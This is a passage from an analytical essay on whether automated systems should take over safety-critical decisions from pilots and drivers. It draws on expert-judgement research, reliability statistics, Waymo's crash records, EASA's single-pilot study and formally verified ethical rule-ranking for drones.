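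Both flights are famous because they ended well, so they show that a skilled crew can sometimes save an aircraft, but not how often. Experienced people also misread emergencies. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the most technologically advanced cruisers in the US Navy, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. The research movement to which Klein belongs took shape after that failure.

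### Can pilots get the practice another way?

Simulator training is the best way to make up for pilots' lack of practice with real emergencies. An instructor can simulate the failure of both engines, let the pilot crash, explain why and repeat the exercise. Pilots get quick, clear feedback, which real emergencies rarely provide, and Kahneman and Klein count virtual experience as part of how fire commanders learn. However, someone has to anticipate the emergency and get its details right. A crew that has practised losing both engines at cruising altitude has learned to run a long checklist, which is of limited use at 3,000 feet. Developers can also train software in simulators, far more often than any pilot can practise, so simulator training is a weak reason for preferring the pilot.

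Another possible answer is that people apply what they learned from similar cases. The captain of Flight 1549 had presumably judged thousands of descents with the engines running, and much of that knowledge still applied without them. But similarity can mislead. Some of the signs of infection that the neonatal nurses relied on were the opposite of those in adults, so an excellent nurse from an adult ward could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Kahneman and Klein also mention firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structural supports. The firefighters had no opportunity to learn from earlier fires how such a building behaves.

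General life experience is a less convincing source of skill. Being fifty and having raised children does not give anyone practice at judging a glide. It does supply background knowledge that Fisher and colleagues worry about leaving out of software, such as that a river is flat and has boats on it that might pick people up. But that is a reason to keep a person involved only until someone writes this knowledge into the machine's requirements.

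Klein emphasises that experts can recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. A good doctor notices when a patient fits no familiar category and starts looking deliberately for the diagnosis. On this view, the Qantas crew's experience was valuable because it enabled them to recognise that they should slow down. Kahneman is more concerned that people are bad at telling their sound intuitions from their unsound ones.

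Kahneman and Klein reconcile these points by distinguishing what experts notice about the outside world from what they notice about their own thinking. Experts can be good at noticing that a patient or an aircraft is behaving oddly, but still be poor at noticing that their own hunch is unfounded.

### The simulator trials of Flight 1549

Investigators of the Hudson ditching wanted to know whether the captain could have returned to LaGuardia. CBS News reports that pilots in Airbus's simulators in Toulouse repeatedly landed back at LaGuardia, but only when they turned as soon as the engines lost power. To do the same, the real crew would have had to decide with little or no time to assess the situation, and without knowing whether they could glide that far.

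Delay changed the result of the simulated returns to LaGuardia. The most specific figures come from FunFactz, a popular-facts website and so a weak source. It reports thirteen attempts, some of which succeeded with an immediate turn, and a crash short of the runway when the investigators added 35 seconds for deciding. Financial Advisor's *Crash Investigators Pan Their Casting as Villains in Sully* gives the same overall picture. The NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect any pilot to turn back without taking a few seconds to assess the situation, and by then it was too late to reach the airport. Airbus agreed. It called a return "technically feasible" but thought the river the most appropriate choice, according to a filing quoted in MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010).

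The captain's judgement was good by human standards, but a faster decision-maker might have reached a runway. Engineers later ran a flight-planning program on the accident and calculated that the plane could have reached LaGuardia if the approach had begun within about sixteen seconds of the bird strike. The program produced a plan in less than a second on an ordinary computer. Planning the glide required no experience of emergencies because the glide follows from physics.

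But the engineers had told the program that there was no thrust. In the air, someone has to establish whether the engines are producing thrust and whether they are likely to recover. NTSB (2010) noted in a letter that sensors on the engines then on sale could detect a problem but not identify the type of damage. A machine that turned back at once would lose little if the engines recovered. If they didn't and the glide fell short, the aircraft would come down among buildings, perhaps with the river no longer in reach. The case therefore supports giving the crew an instant calculation of which runways they can reach, but it is weaker support for letting a machine choose between the runway and the river.

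### Experts against formulas

Kahneman's scepticism about experts goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as success at college and reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were still more accurate in almost every study.

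Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, repeated the comparison with 136 studies of human health and behaviour. As Kahneman and Klein summarise the results, the formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental-health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

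Much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency. People often reach different conclusions when given the same case twice, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. In a study published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests. He built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

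A go-around assistant trained to predict what pilots do might make better decisions than those pilots, because it would not reproduce their random errors. But it would keep any bias towards landing that the pilots shared.

These results may apply only partly to pilots. Most of the studies concerned outcomes that are hard for anybody to predict, and the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than people were. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people do worse than algorithms where cues are weak, which is a narrower claim than that people are poor judges. Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, objects that the researchers tested single, separate decisions in the laboratory rather than real clinical work. A captain's decision in an emergency is even less like those laboratory tests, because each action changes the situation the crew faces next.

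### The broken leg

Meehl allowed an exception. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare, but a broken leg is easy to see and almost certain to keep him at home.

Experts are tempted to treat too many cases as exceptions to a statistical prediction, because every case has something unusual about it. If 80 per cent of similar delinquents reoffend, the best estimate for a particular delinquent is 80 per cent, unless some further fact about him predicts what he will do. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that this reasoning was a mistake, because the particular delinquent was certain either to reoffend or not to. Even if that is true, a forecaster who doesn't know which he will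 do has no better estimate.

Experts who claim too many exceptions can do worse than the formula they overrule. In an invented example, a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 of 100 cases, and two of its ten errors are true broken legs. An expert who overrules it only in those two cases raises the score to 92. Another expert overrules it in the same two cases and in ten others that merely look unusual. The formula was probably right in about nine of those ten, so this expert corrects three errors and introduces nine, which lowers the score to 84, but will still remember being right about the broken legs.

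Losing both engines at 3,000 feet is clearly a "broken leg", a definite fact that justifies overriding the usual rule. An unstable approach usually isn't, yet most crews continue as if theirs were an exception. Some of them may be right, since the limits an airline sets for a stable approach at a given height are not a statistical forecast of accidents. But a crew's feeling that this approach is different deserves little weight unless the crew can point to an equally definite fact.

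### What a machine learns from

Machines can accumulate experience much faster than people. The Germanwings captain had 6,763 flying hours. A fleet of 300 airliners, each flying ten hours a day, would record that many in less than two and a half days, and engineers could use all of it to train one system. Pilots learn from each other's flights too, through training and accident reports, but no pilot can absorb every flight in a fleet. However, every aircraft using the shared system would have the same gaps in its training.

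Most of those hours would be uneventful, however, and even a million hours of cruising might include no example of a turbine disc passing through a wing. Developers can add simulated emergencies and vary the height, wind and damage far more than an instructor has time for. But like the instructor, they still depend on someone having imagined that kind of emergency and modelled it accurately.

Recorded flights also show only what the crew did and how it turned out, not what would have happened otherwise, so a machine trained on them has the same difficulty with go-arounds as the pilots. Simulation can supply the missing outcomes, because developers can take one unstable approach and simulate both landing and going around thousands of times. For this decision, that might make a machine's training better than a pilot's experience, as long as the simulator faithfully reproduces gusts, wet runways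 and late corrections.

Kahneman and Klein list several requirements for replacing judgement with an algorithm, including confidence that it uses the right variables, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete. A go-around assistant might meet all of these on ordinary approaches. But an event like Qantas 32 has no body of similar cases, and nobody could be confident that the algorithm used the right variables, so it may be no better prepared for such an emergency than the crew.

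The machine's response in that case depends on its design. A learned system normally produces an answer for any data, however strange, and Zhang and colleagues note that such models can be wrong with high confidence. Kahneman describes a similar weakness in people. Designers can add a separate check that raises an alarm when incoming data differ too much from the training data, which would be roughly like the doctor noticing that a patient fits no category. Evidence that the check works would have to come from emergencies its developers had never seen.

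People may be better at reasoning beyond an automated system's limits when they have been thinking for themselves. Zhang and colleagues had 32 professional pilots choose alternate airports with different kinds of computer support. Some pilots got recommendations once an emergency began. Others got no recommendations, but throughout the flight the system pointed out possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway. This continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and adding recommendations to it made their decisions faster. Pilots usually have some time to decide where to divert, so the result may not carry over to a decision at 300 feet.

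An alarm is also useful only if there is something safe to do next. On an ordinary approach, a machine that doesn't recognise the situation can usually go around, which carries less risk than continuing and gives the crew time to think. Flight 1549 didn't have the thrust to climb away, so neither a pilot nor a machine could have delayed the decision.

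## Whether being safer than a human is enough

Pilots and machines both fail in some emergencies, so the case for automation usually rests on averages. Its supporters appeal to comparative safety, which is the expected harm when the machine decides, set against the expected harm when a human decides in the same conditions. (Expected harm weights each possible outcome by its probability.) Set out in steps, the argument is:

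1. A safety-critical decision should go to whoever can be expected to cause the least harm in making it.
2. For this decision, that is the machine.
3. No other moral reason outweighs the difference in harm.
4. Therefore the decision should go to the machine.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. Crash statistics can help show whether the machine causes less harm, but not whether the least harmful candidate should decide or whether anything else matters more.

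### Does the decision belong to the safest candidate?

The opening premise needs a small correction so that it compares the machine and the human on the same work, carrying the same people to the same places. Otherwise, it would favour an air traffic control system that grounds every aircraft.

Another objection is that people don't normally hand decisions to whoever would make them best. A passenger who would land a plane slightly better than the captain may not take the controls for that reason alone. A defender of the argument can reply that this rule prevents harm, because letting passengers challenge the captain would itself be dangerous. On this reply, airlines and regulators should apply the premise when they decide in advance who or what will fly the plane, but nobody can use it to justify taking over in flight.

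That seems correct, but it widens the choice to include ways of dividing the work between human and machine. A machine that flies most approaches and leaves a few kinds to the crew might do better than either alone, so showing that a machine beats a human doesn't show that it beats every available mixture.

Averages can also hide whether harm comes steadily or in rare, large failures. Suppose human crews cause ten crashes a year. A machine causes none in most years, but one year in twenty a faulty software update causes a hundred. The machine averages five crashes a year, half the human figure. But nobody can estimate "one year in twenty" well for an event that hasn't happened yet. If the true figure is one year in eight, the machine averages 12.5 crashes a year, more than the human crews. Some people would also think a hundred crashes in one week worse than a hundred spread over a decade,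 but the main concern here is whether the machine really is safer.

### How long a machine must run to prove itself

Competent humans rarely cause fatal accidents, so a machine has to run for a very long time before a record without any is good evidence of its safety. Suppose a machine has a fatal failure with probability $r$ in each mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is $(1-r)^n$, which is almost exactly $e^{-rn}$ for small $r$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below $r$, its developers need enough miles without a fatal failure that a machine with rate $r$ would have only a 5 per cent chance of matching them. Setting $e^{-rn} = 0.05$ gives $rn = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, so they need about $3/r$ miles.

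About one person dies on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving car would have to drive roughly 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated 275 million miles from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

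The $3/r$ requirement is the best case, in which no one dies during the run. With one death it rises to about $4.7/r$, and with two to about $6.3/r$. Developers who meet the requirement have shown only that the machine's fatality rate is below the human one, and they still know little about how far below. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the machine's rate is close to the human one, measuring it to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far.

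Demonstrating safety is even harder in aviation, where regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing this requires about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take a fleet of 300 airliners, each flying ten hours a day, about 2,700 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical testing cannot establish that software is reliable enough for life-critical use. Having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one still works if another fails, is a popular workaround, but according to the paper it doesn't solve the problem. Two versions that each failed once in 100,000 hours would hardly ever fail together if their failures were independent. But programmers can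 make the same mistake or work from the same faulty specification, and showing that they haven't would take as much testing as establishing the reliability directly. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly finds that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

A clean safety record is evidence only about the version of the software that produced it, and only for the conditions it encountered within the range its designers built and tested it for. After a major update or in a first snowy winter, the record is weaker evidence that the system is safe, and there is no formula for how much weaker.

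Regulators therefore accept other kinds of evidence. For an airliner, engineers estimate how often each physical part fails, show by analysis that no single failure is catastrophic, and add backups. For the software, they check how the developers worked: whether every requirement has matching code and tests, and whether independent reviewers looked for errors. These checks give good grounds for confidence but don't produce a failure rate. For cars, the alternatives in the RAND report include simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and small pilot studies, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. Developers may also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable.

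When a regulator first lets a machine carry passengers, nobody has measured its fatality rate. The premise that the machine causes the least harm is still a forecast, and regulators can get the data that could confirm it only by letting the machine drive.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the longest such record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driving seat. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

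| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |

The human figures come from police reports and exclude motorways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human any-injury figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't adjust the serious-injury figure for unreported crashes.

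A company's account of its own safety deserves an outside check. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published one on Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a human driver would typically have reported to the police. They counted 64, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06. The check was not fully independent, because Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage.

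Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that 50 million miles is tiny beside the 222 billion that humans drove in the same places. But the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller crash count, and Waymo's 64 crashes are enough for the comparison. Allowing for chance alone, the true Waymo rate would be between about 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, still far below the human rate of 4.06. A stronger objection is that the researchers had to judge which crashes counted as reportable. To close the gap, though, they would have had to miss about 140 reportable driverless crashes while finding 64, which is hard to believe.

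The results vary by city. According to IIHS figures quoted by Jalopnik, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than humans in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo itself reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, so they could both be right, but a single percentage for Waymo leaves out much of this variation.

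Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets are milder, and a comparison by district only partly corrects for that. Waymo's cars also had a larger share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did. That could mean that the cars detect their surroundings less well at night than their sensors suggest, or just that taxis do more of their driving then.

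The record is thinnest on deaths. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion piece favourable to Waymo, counts two fatal crashes in 220 million driverless miles, neither of which killed anyone riding in the Waymo. That is about 0.9 per 100 million miles, close to the national death rate, although the national figure counts deaths rather than crashes and includes motorways. With only two events, the true rate could be as high as 2.9. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and doesn't report them separately. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but doesn't prove one, because a machine could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a few unusual fatal ones.

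A lower rate per mile also does not necessarily mean that fewer people are hurt. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, while Waymo was expanding there. The article calls this a rise of 2.6 per cent, but its own numbers give 0.4 per cent. A taxi fleet that does a small part of a city's driving could also hardly change the total much. The article's better argument is that cheap robotaxis may draw people away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars.

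Waymo is wrong to reply that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased. At its reported injury-crash rate, it would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before it did more harm than good. That is very reassuring if its passengers would otherwise have driven, but if they would have taken the train, Waymo replaces no driving and every mile adds a little risk. The net effect on safety therefore depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled, and neither Waymo nor its critics give good figures for that.

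### Safer than which human?

The average driver is an odd standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41 per cent of fatal US crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent. A machine could be safer than this average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

Nobody has a crash rate for such a driver, because police record how many crashes involve alcohol but nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Waymo instead uses simulations to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. As a crude calculation, if sober, attentive drivers avoided every crash involving any of the three factors, and the percentages for fatal crashes also held for serious injuries, the 58 serious crashes expected of humans would fall to about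 27. Waymo had three. Both assumptions favour the sober driver, so Waymo's advantage on serious injuries probably holds under the stricter standard. An advantage on deaths would be harder to prove, because halving the target rate doubles the distance Waymo must drive without a death, to around 600 million miles.

The right comparison depends on what the machine replaces. A robotaxi should be compared with a drunk driver if its passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk, and with a taxi driver if the passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi. The age of the human-driven cars also matters, because some crashes by human drivers involve old vehicles without automatic braking. A study that Waymo took part in examined insurance claims over 25 million miles driven by its self-driving cars. It found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars overall, and 90 per cent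 fewer than for the newest human-driven cars.

A report from Open Plans, a New York campaign group, and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program compared Waymo with professional drivers. As City Journal summarises it, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles nationally, while New York's taxis and ride-hail cars had 2.15. But Waymo had a higher rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, with three in 220 million miles against 16 in 1.75 billion for the New York drivers. The report's headline claim was that Waymo's rate of these crashes is significantly higher. Three crashes are too few to show this, and the report conceded that the data "cannot rule out" comparable rates.

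That reversal is also suspect because these figures imply that a New York taxi driver has a serious crash about once every 110 million miles, while the average driver in Waymo's cities has one about every 5 million. Low speed limits and professional skill might explain part of the gap, but they could hardly explain a more than twentyfold difference. The police probably used different definitions of "serious" in the two sets of records.

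The law requires airliners to have two pilots, who must be sober and have passed repeated tests. A machine that takes over a decision from them has to make it better than two professionals who check each other. That is a much higher standard than the one Waymo has had to meet, which is the average human driver.

### The failures that pilots correct

Supporters of automation often cite the share of accidents that involve human error. Kalra and Paddock put it above 90 per cent for US road crashes, and the usual figure for aviation is 70 to 80 per cent. These percentages do not show how many accidents removing the human would prevent, because they leave out the accidents that people prevented. When a pump fails and the crew deals with it, the aircraft lands safely and accident statistics do not include the event. A machine that replaced the crew would have to avoid their errors and also handle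 the failures they now correct.

Those corrections appear to be common. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by a US working group on flight-deck automation drawn from the regulator and the industry, reported that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of normal flights. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), by Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, applied that figure to ten years of worldwide jet traffic, with about 244 million flights and 388 accidents. If human error caused 80 per cent of the accidents, it caused about 310. If crews handled a malfunction on 20 per cent of the flights, they did so on about 49 million, or roughly 157,000 flights for every accident attributed to human error.

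Many malfunctions are trivial, and existing automation could have handled some of the others, so the ratio doesn't show that pilots prevented 157,000 accidents for each one they caused. Pilots prevented more accidents than they caused only if more than one in 157,000 of those malfunctions would have become an accident without a pilot. At one in 10,000, they would have prevented about 4,900 accidents, and at one in a million, only about 49. Nobody knows the true rate, which would depend on the machine that replaced them.

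Records of go-around decisions have the same gap. They show landings that went wrong after a crew decided badly, but contain much less about approaches that a crew rescued with a small correction. A designer who works only from the accidents will make the machine look better than it is.

### One pilot in the cruise

EASA has tried to find out what the second pilot contributes by examining what would happen without one. Manufacturers had proposed that on long flights one pilot could fly the cruise alone for two hours or more while the other slept, so that airlines would need fewer pilots per flight. Automation would have to make up for the absent pilot. EASA required a level of safety "at least equivalent" to that of current two-pilot flying.

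Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined flight scenarios one at a time: a fire, a thunderstorm ahead, an unexpected change of speed, a sick passenger. For each, they asked what the second pilot does now and whether a system or procedure could do it instead. They drew on earlier research, interviews, a survey and two sets of simulator experiments.

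Some results favoured the proposal, though the number of participants was small. Lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable, although they were bored, and crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But in one experiment, a pilot alone in the cockpit during a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport to divert to. The error was corrected only after the other pilot returned, and accident statistics do not record such corrections.

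The hardest problems were these:

- **Incapacity.** In one simulation study, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Available sensors are less accurate, especially when the pilot is confused and not unconscious.
- **Waking up.** Sleepers can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after they wake. In the simulator, most pilots found it hard to sit out a fixed recovery period while something was going wrong.
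- **Cross-checking.** The researchers found no technology or procedure that replaced a colleague who notices a mistake.

Toilet breaks were also a concern, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between visits, and the planned solo period was 120 to 150 minutes.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA says this applies to current cockpit designs and within the limits of the research. The study didn't show that flying with one pilot in the cruise is more dangerous. The researchers couldn't assess some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot because the manufacturers hadn't given them the details. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, draws the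 stronger conclusion that automation cannot compensate for the missing pilot without compromising safety, which may be true but isn't established by the study.

The study's method was also stricter than the comparative safety argument, which considers only total harm and so lets a gain in one kind of emergency offset a loss in another. The researchers looked for equivalence in each scenario and couldn't show it in some. Perhaps better-rested pilots would make fewer mistakes on landing, and this would outweigh a slower response to a heart attack during cruise, but the researchers said they couldn't tell whether the extra rest would reduce fatigue at all. When so little can be measured, it is easy to claim an overall gain that nobody can check, so requiring equivalence in each scenario was a sensible precaution.

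### The people who would have lived

Even perfect evidence that machines are safer than humans would not settle whether being safer is enough. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, and that machines would kill 40. Because machines make different mistakes, some of those 40 would not be among the 100. If human drivers would have killed only 25 of them, switching to machines saves 75 people but kills 15 who would otherwise have lived.

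The case for counting totals is that 60 more people are alive at the end of the year. Before the year begins, nobody knows who will be among the 15. If the city has a million people and the risk falls evenly, each person's chance of being killed drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000. Each of the 15 therefore had good reason beforehand to prefer the machines, though whether the city must ask them is a separate matter. If the city keeps human drivers, 75 people will die who would have lived with the machines. They are easy to forget because nobody will know who they are. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association of US state road-safety officials similarly complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

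The family of one woman among the 15 can also object that she would be alive if the city had not made this choice, and that the 75 survivors are no compensation to her. People don't generally accept that saving more lives overall justifies any death it involves. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the patient's organs.

But the surgeon uses the patient to save the five, and he knows whom he is killing. The city doesn't know who the 15 will be, and their deaths contribute nothing to saving the 75. Vaccination is a closer comparison. A vaccine may prevent thousands of deaths and cause a few, some of them in people who would never have caught the disease. Most people accept this if the risk to each person is small, doctors watch for harm, and the injured receive help. On that view, the claims of the 15 don't rule out the machines, but the city owes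 their families more than the assurance that fewer people died overall.

The objection is much stronger if the risk falls unevenly. If human drivers killed 90 people in cars and 10 on foot, and machines killed 20 of each, the total would still fall from 100 to 40, but pedestrian deaths would double. The change would no longer be a good bet for someone who never travels by car. She would bear extra risk so that other people could be safer, and saving 60 lives may or may not justify that.

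A fall in total injuries could hide a rise for one group of road users, so regulators need crash data broken down by group. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, but without mileage it can't show whether any type has become more frequent. Waymo does report rates, with 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. So there is no sign that any of these groups has been made less safe for the others' benefit, although some individuals may still have died who would have lived with a human driving.

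The 15 also have a stronger complaint if their deaths were avoidable. Suppose engineers know of a fix that would prevent all 15. The 40 deaths should then be compared with the 25 that would remain after the fix, and the 100 that human drivers used to cause are no excuse for leaving the fault in place. The city should still start with the machines it has and make the developers finish the fix. If the fix takes a year, starting now means 40 deaths in that year, while keeping human drivers until it is ready means 100. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study that similarly found that deploying slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

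## Decisions that require departing from the rules

Some safety-critical decisions are hard even though the rule is clear, because following it would do harm. In the example from Fisher and colleagues mentioned earlier, a failing drone will crash among people unless it crosses a geofence and comes down on empty land.

US law lets an airline captain break rules in an emergency, but that permission doesn't help anyone recognise the emergency. Fisher and colleagues want regulators to answer three questions before a machine takes over such decisions: when it should override a rule, how it can detect those situations, and how it should then choose what to do. The answers may depend on the country. They report that, when they were writing, German law did not let drivers exceed a speed limit even to save a life, on the ground that saving one person does not justify endangering another.

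### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues sort a machine's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer makes constant small corrections, as an autopilot does. Above it, the rules layer applies explicit requirements such as the rules of the air. The principles layer handles unusual situations that no rule covers or that may require the machine to break a rule. It contains general principles, ordered by priority, and pilots call the human equivalent airmanship.

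In the failing drone, the reactions layer would keep the aircraft as level as the damage allows, and the rules layer would keep it outside the geofence. The principles layer would have to put people's lives ahead of the boundary. Keeping the layers separate lets engineers check each one with a suitable method.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, describe software of this kind and a proof that it picks the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". Their earlier paper on the same approach, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, gives worked examples for an unmanned aircraft. The designers rank the things the aircraft should avoid by how bad each would be. If the aircraft runs out of ordinary plans, a planning program proposes new ones and labels each with the harms and rule violations it risks.

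In one example, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places to come down.

| To be avoided (5 is worst) | Field with power lines | Field with people | Empty public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Colliding with people | | Risked | |
| 4. Damaging critical infrastructure | Risked | | Risked |
| 3. Colliding with objects on the ground | Risked | | |
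| 2. Breaking the 500-foot low-flying rule | Risked | Risked | Risked |
| 1. Damaging the aircraft itself | Risked | | |

The software compares the worst entry for each plan. The field with people has a 5 and is eliminated. The other two plans tie at 4, so the software compares them at the next rank. There, the field with power lines has a 3 and the road has no entry, so the software chooses to land on the road.

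All three plans break the low-flying rule. The software can still choose one because it treats breaking a rule of the air as one of several outcomes to avoid, and it can break a rule to prevent a worse outcome. If its designers ranked staying inside the geofence below protecting people's lives, the failing drone would cross the geofence to protect them.

### What the proof covers

Dennis and Fisher's group used model checking, in which a program searches every possible run of a system for one that breaks a stated requirement. They tested a case in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require the unmanned aircraft to turn right, but the other aircraft keeps coming, so the unmanned aircraft has to try another plan. The checker explored all the orders in which the remaining plans might succeed or fail, and confirmed that whenever the software chose a plan that involved a violation,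 every other untried plan involved something at least as bad.

Each of these checks took less than half a minute. Checks on larger systems can take much longer, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that verifying four properties in the 2016 work took four days. But the developers run the checks before the flight, so a slow proof takes up their time without delaying the aircraft's decision.

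A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the ranking is correct. In another test case, the unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, a member of staff is on the right, and there are only runway lights on the left. The paper reports that the software turned left, but the program listing for this case reverses the ranks, making a collision with the manned aircraft the least serious outcome and damage to the unmanned one the worst. This is presumably a slip, since the listing for the head-on case has them in the right order. Software with the reversed ranking would have continued straight into the manned aircraft, and a proof that it always followed its ranking would still have succeeded.

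Careful people can also approve a set of principles without seeing its consequences. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a simulated smart home that had to get people out of a fire at night. Its designers used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits some harmful side effects but forbids using a harm as the means to a good end. They gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the light to find their way out, so the small harm of using electricity became a means to their escape. The doctrine forbids this, so the house would not evacuate them.

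The designers had not foreseen this, and the researchers who built the system could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval from the people affected is not enough, and that developers should also test such systems on scenarios where the right answer is known. Testing whether the house always evacuates its occupants during a fire would expose the fault, but developers would first have to think of that test.

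The ranking also ignores how likely or how large a harm is. If people rank above infrastructure, a one-in-a-million chance of hitting one person counts as worse than a certainty of cutting power to a hospital. Designers could weigh harms by their probability and severity instead, but then somebody has to decide how much risk to a person is acceptable to save a power line.

The aircraft's software may also fail to use the ranking when it should. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the designers assumed that the system's behaviour in normal circumstances was ethical by default. The software looks for new plans only when it has none left or the current one isn't working. Suppose a failing drone's ordinary plan is to land at the nearest permitted spot, which is a crowded street. That plan is available and would get the drone onto the ground, so the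 software wouldn't look for another. To avoid this, the drone needs some way to detect that an apparently successful plan is a bad one.

### Can good judgement be written down?

Newer work on machines with explicit principles, mentioned in *Formal Raising* (2026), also checks a system's behaviour over time and in changing surroundings, including that of a drone. But in all these systems, someone has to express the principles in a form that software can use. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, point out that a system that handles conflicts by allowing exceptions needs a model of every exception. They also doubt that ranking rules can resolve real dilemmas. With a ranking, a car's 30 km/h limit for black ice can override a motorway's 80 km/h minimum. A ranking would also produce an answer to a dilemma, but that answer might reflect only the order its designers happened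 to choose.

Some philosophers think a machine cannot have good judgement, however long its developers work on it. They argue that good judgement requires responding to features of a situation that nobody could list in advance, and that a machine can respond only to features on its list.

The idea behind this argument goes back to Aristotle, who observes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are general and some cases will not fit them. A fair judge should then correct the law as the lawmaker would have, had he known of the case. Aristotle compares such a judge's standard to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bends to fit the stone. He also says that people must work out what suits the occasion, as they do in medicine and navigation. He calls the ability to do this well practical wisdom, and thinks it takes years of experience, which is why a young person can be good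 at geometry but not yet wise.

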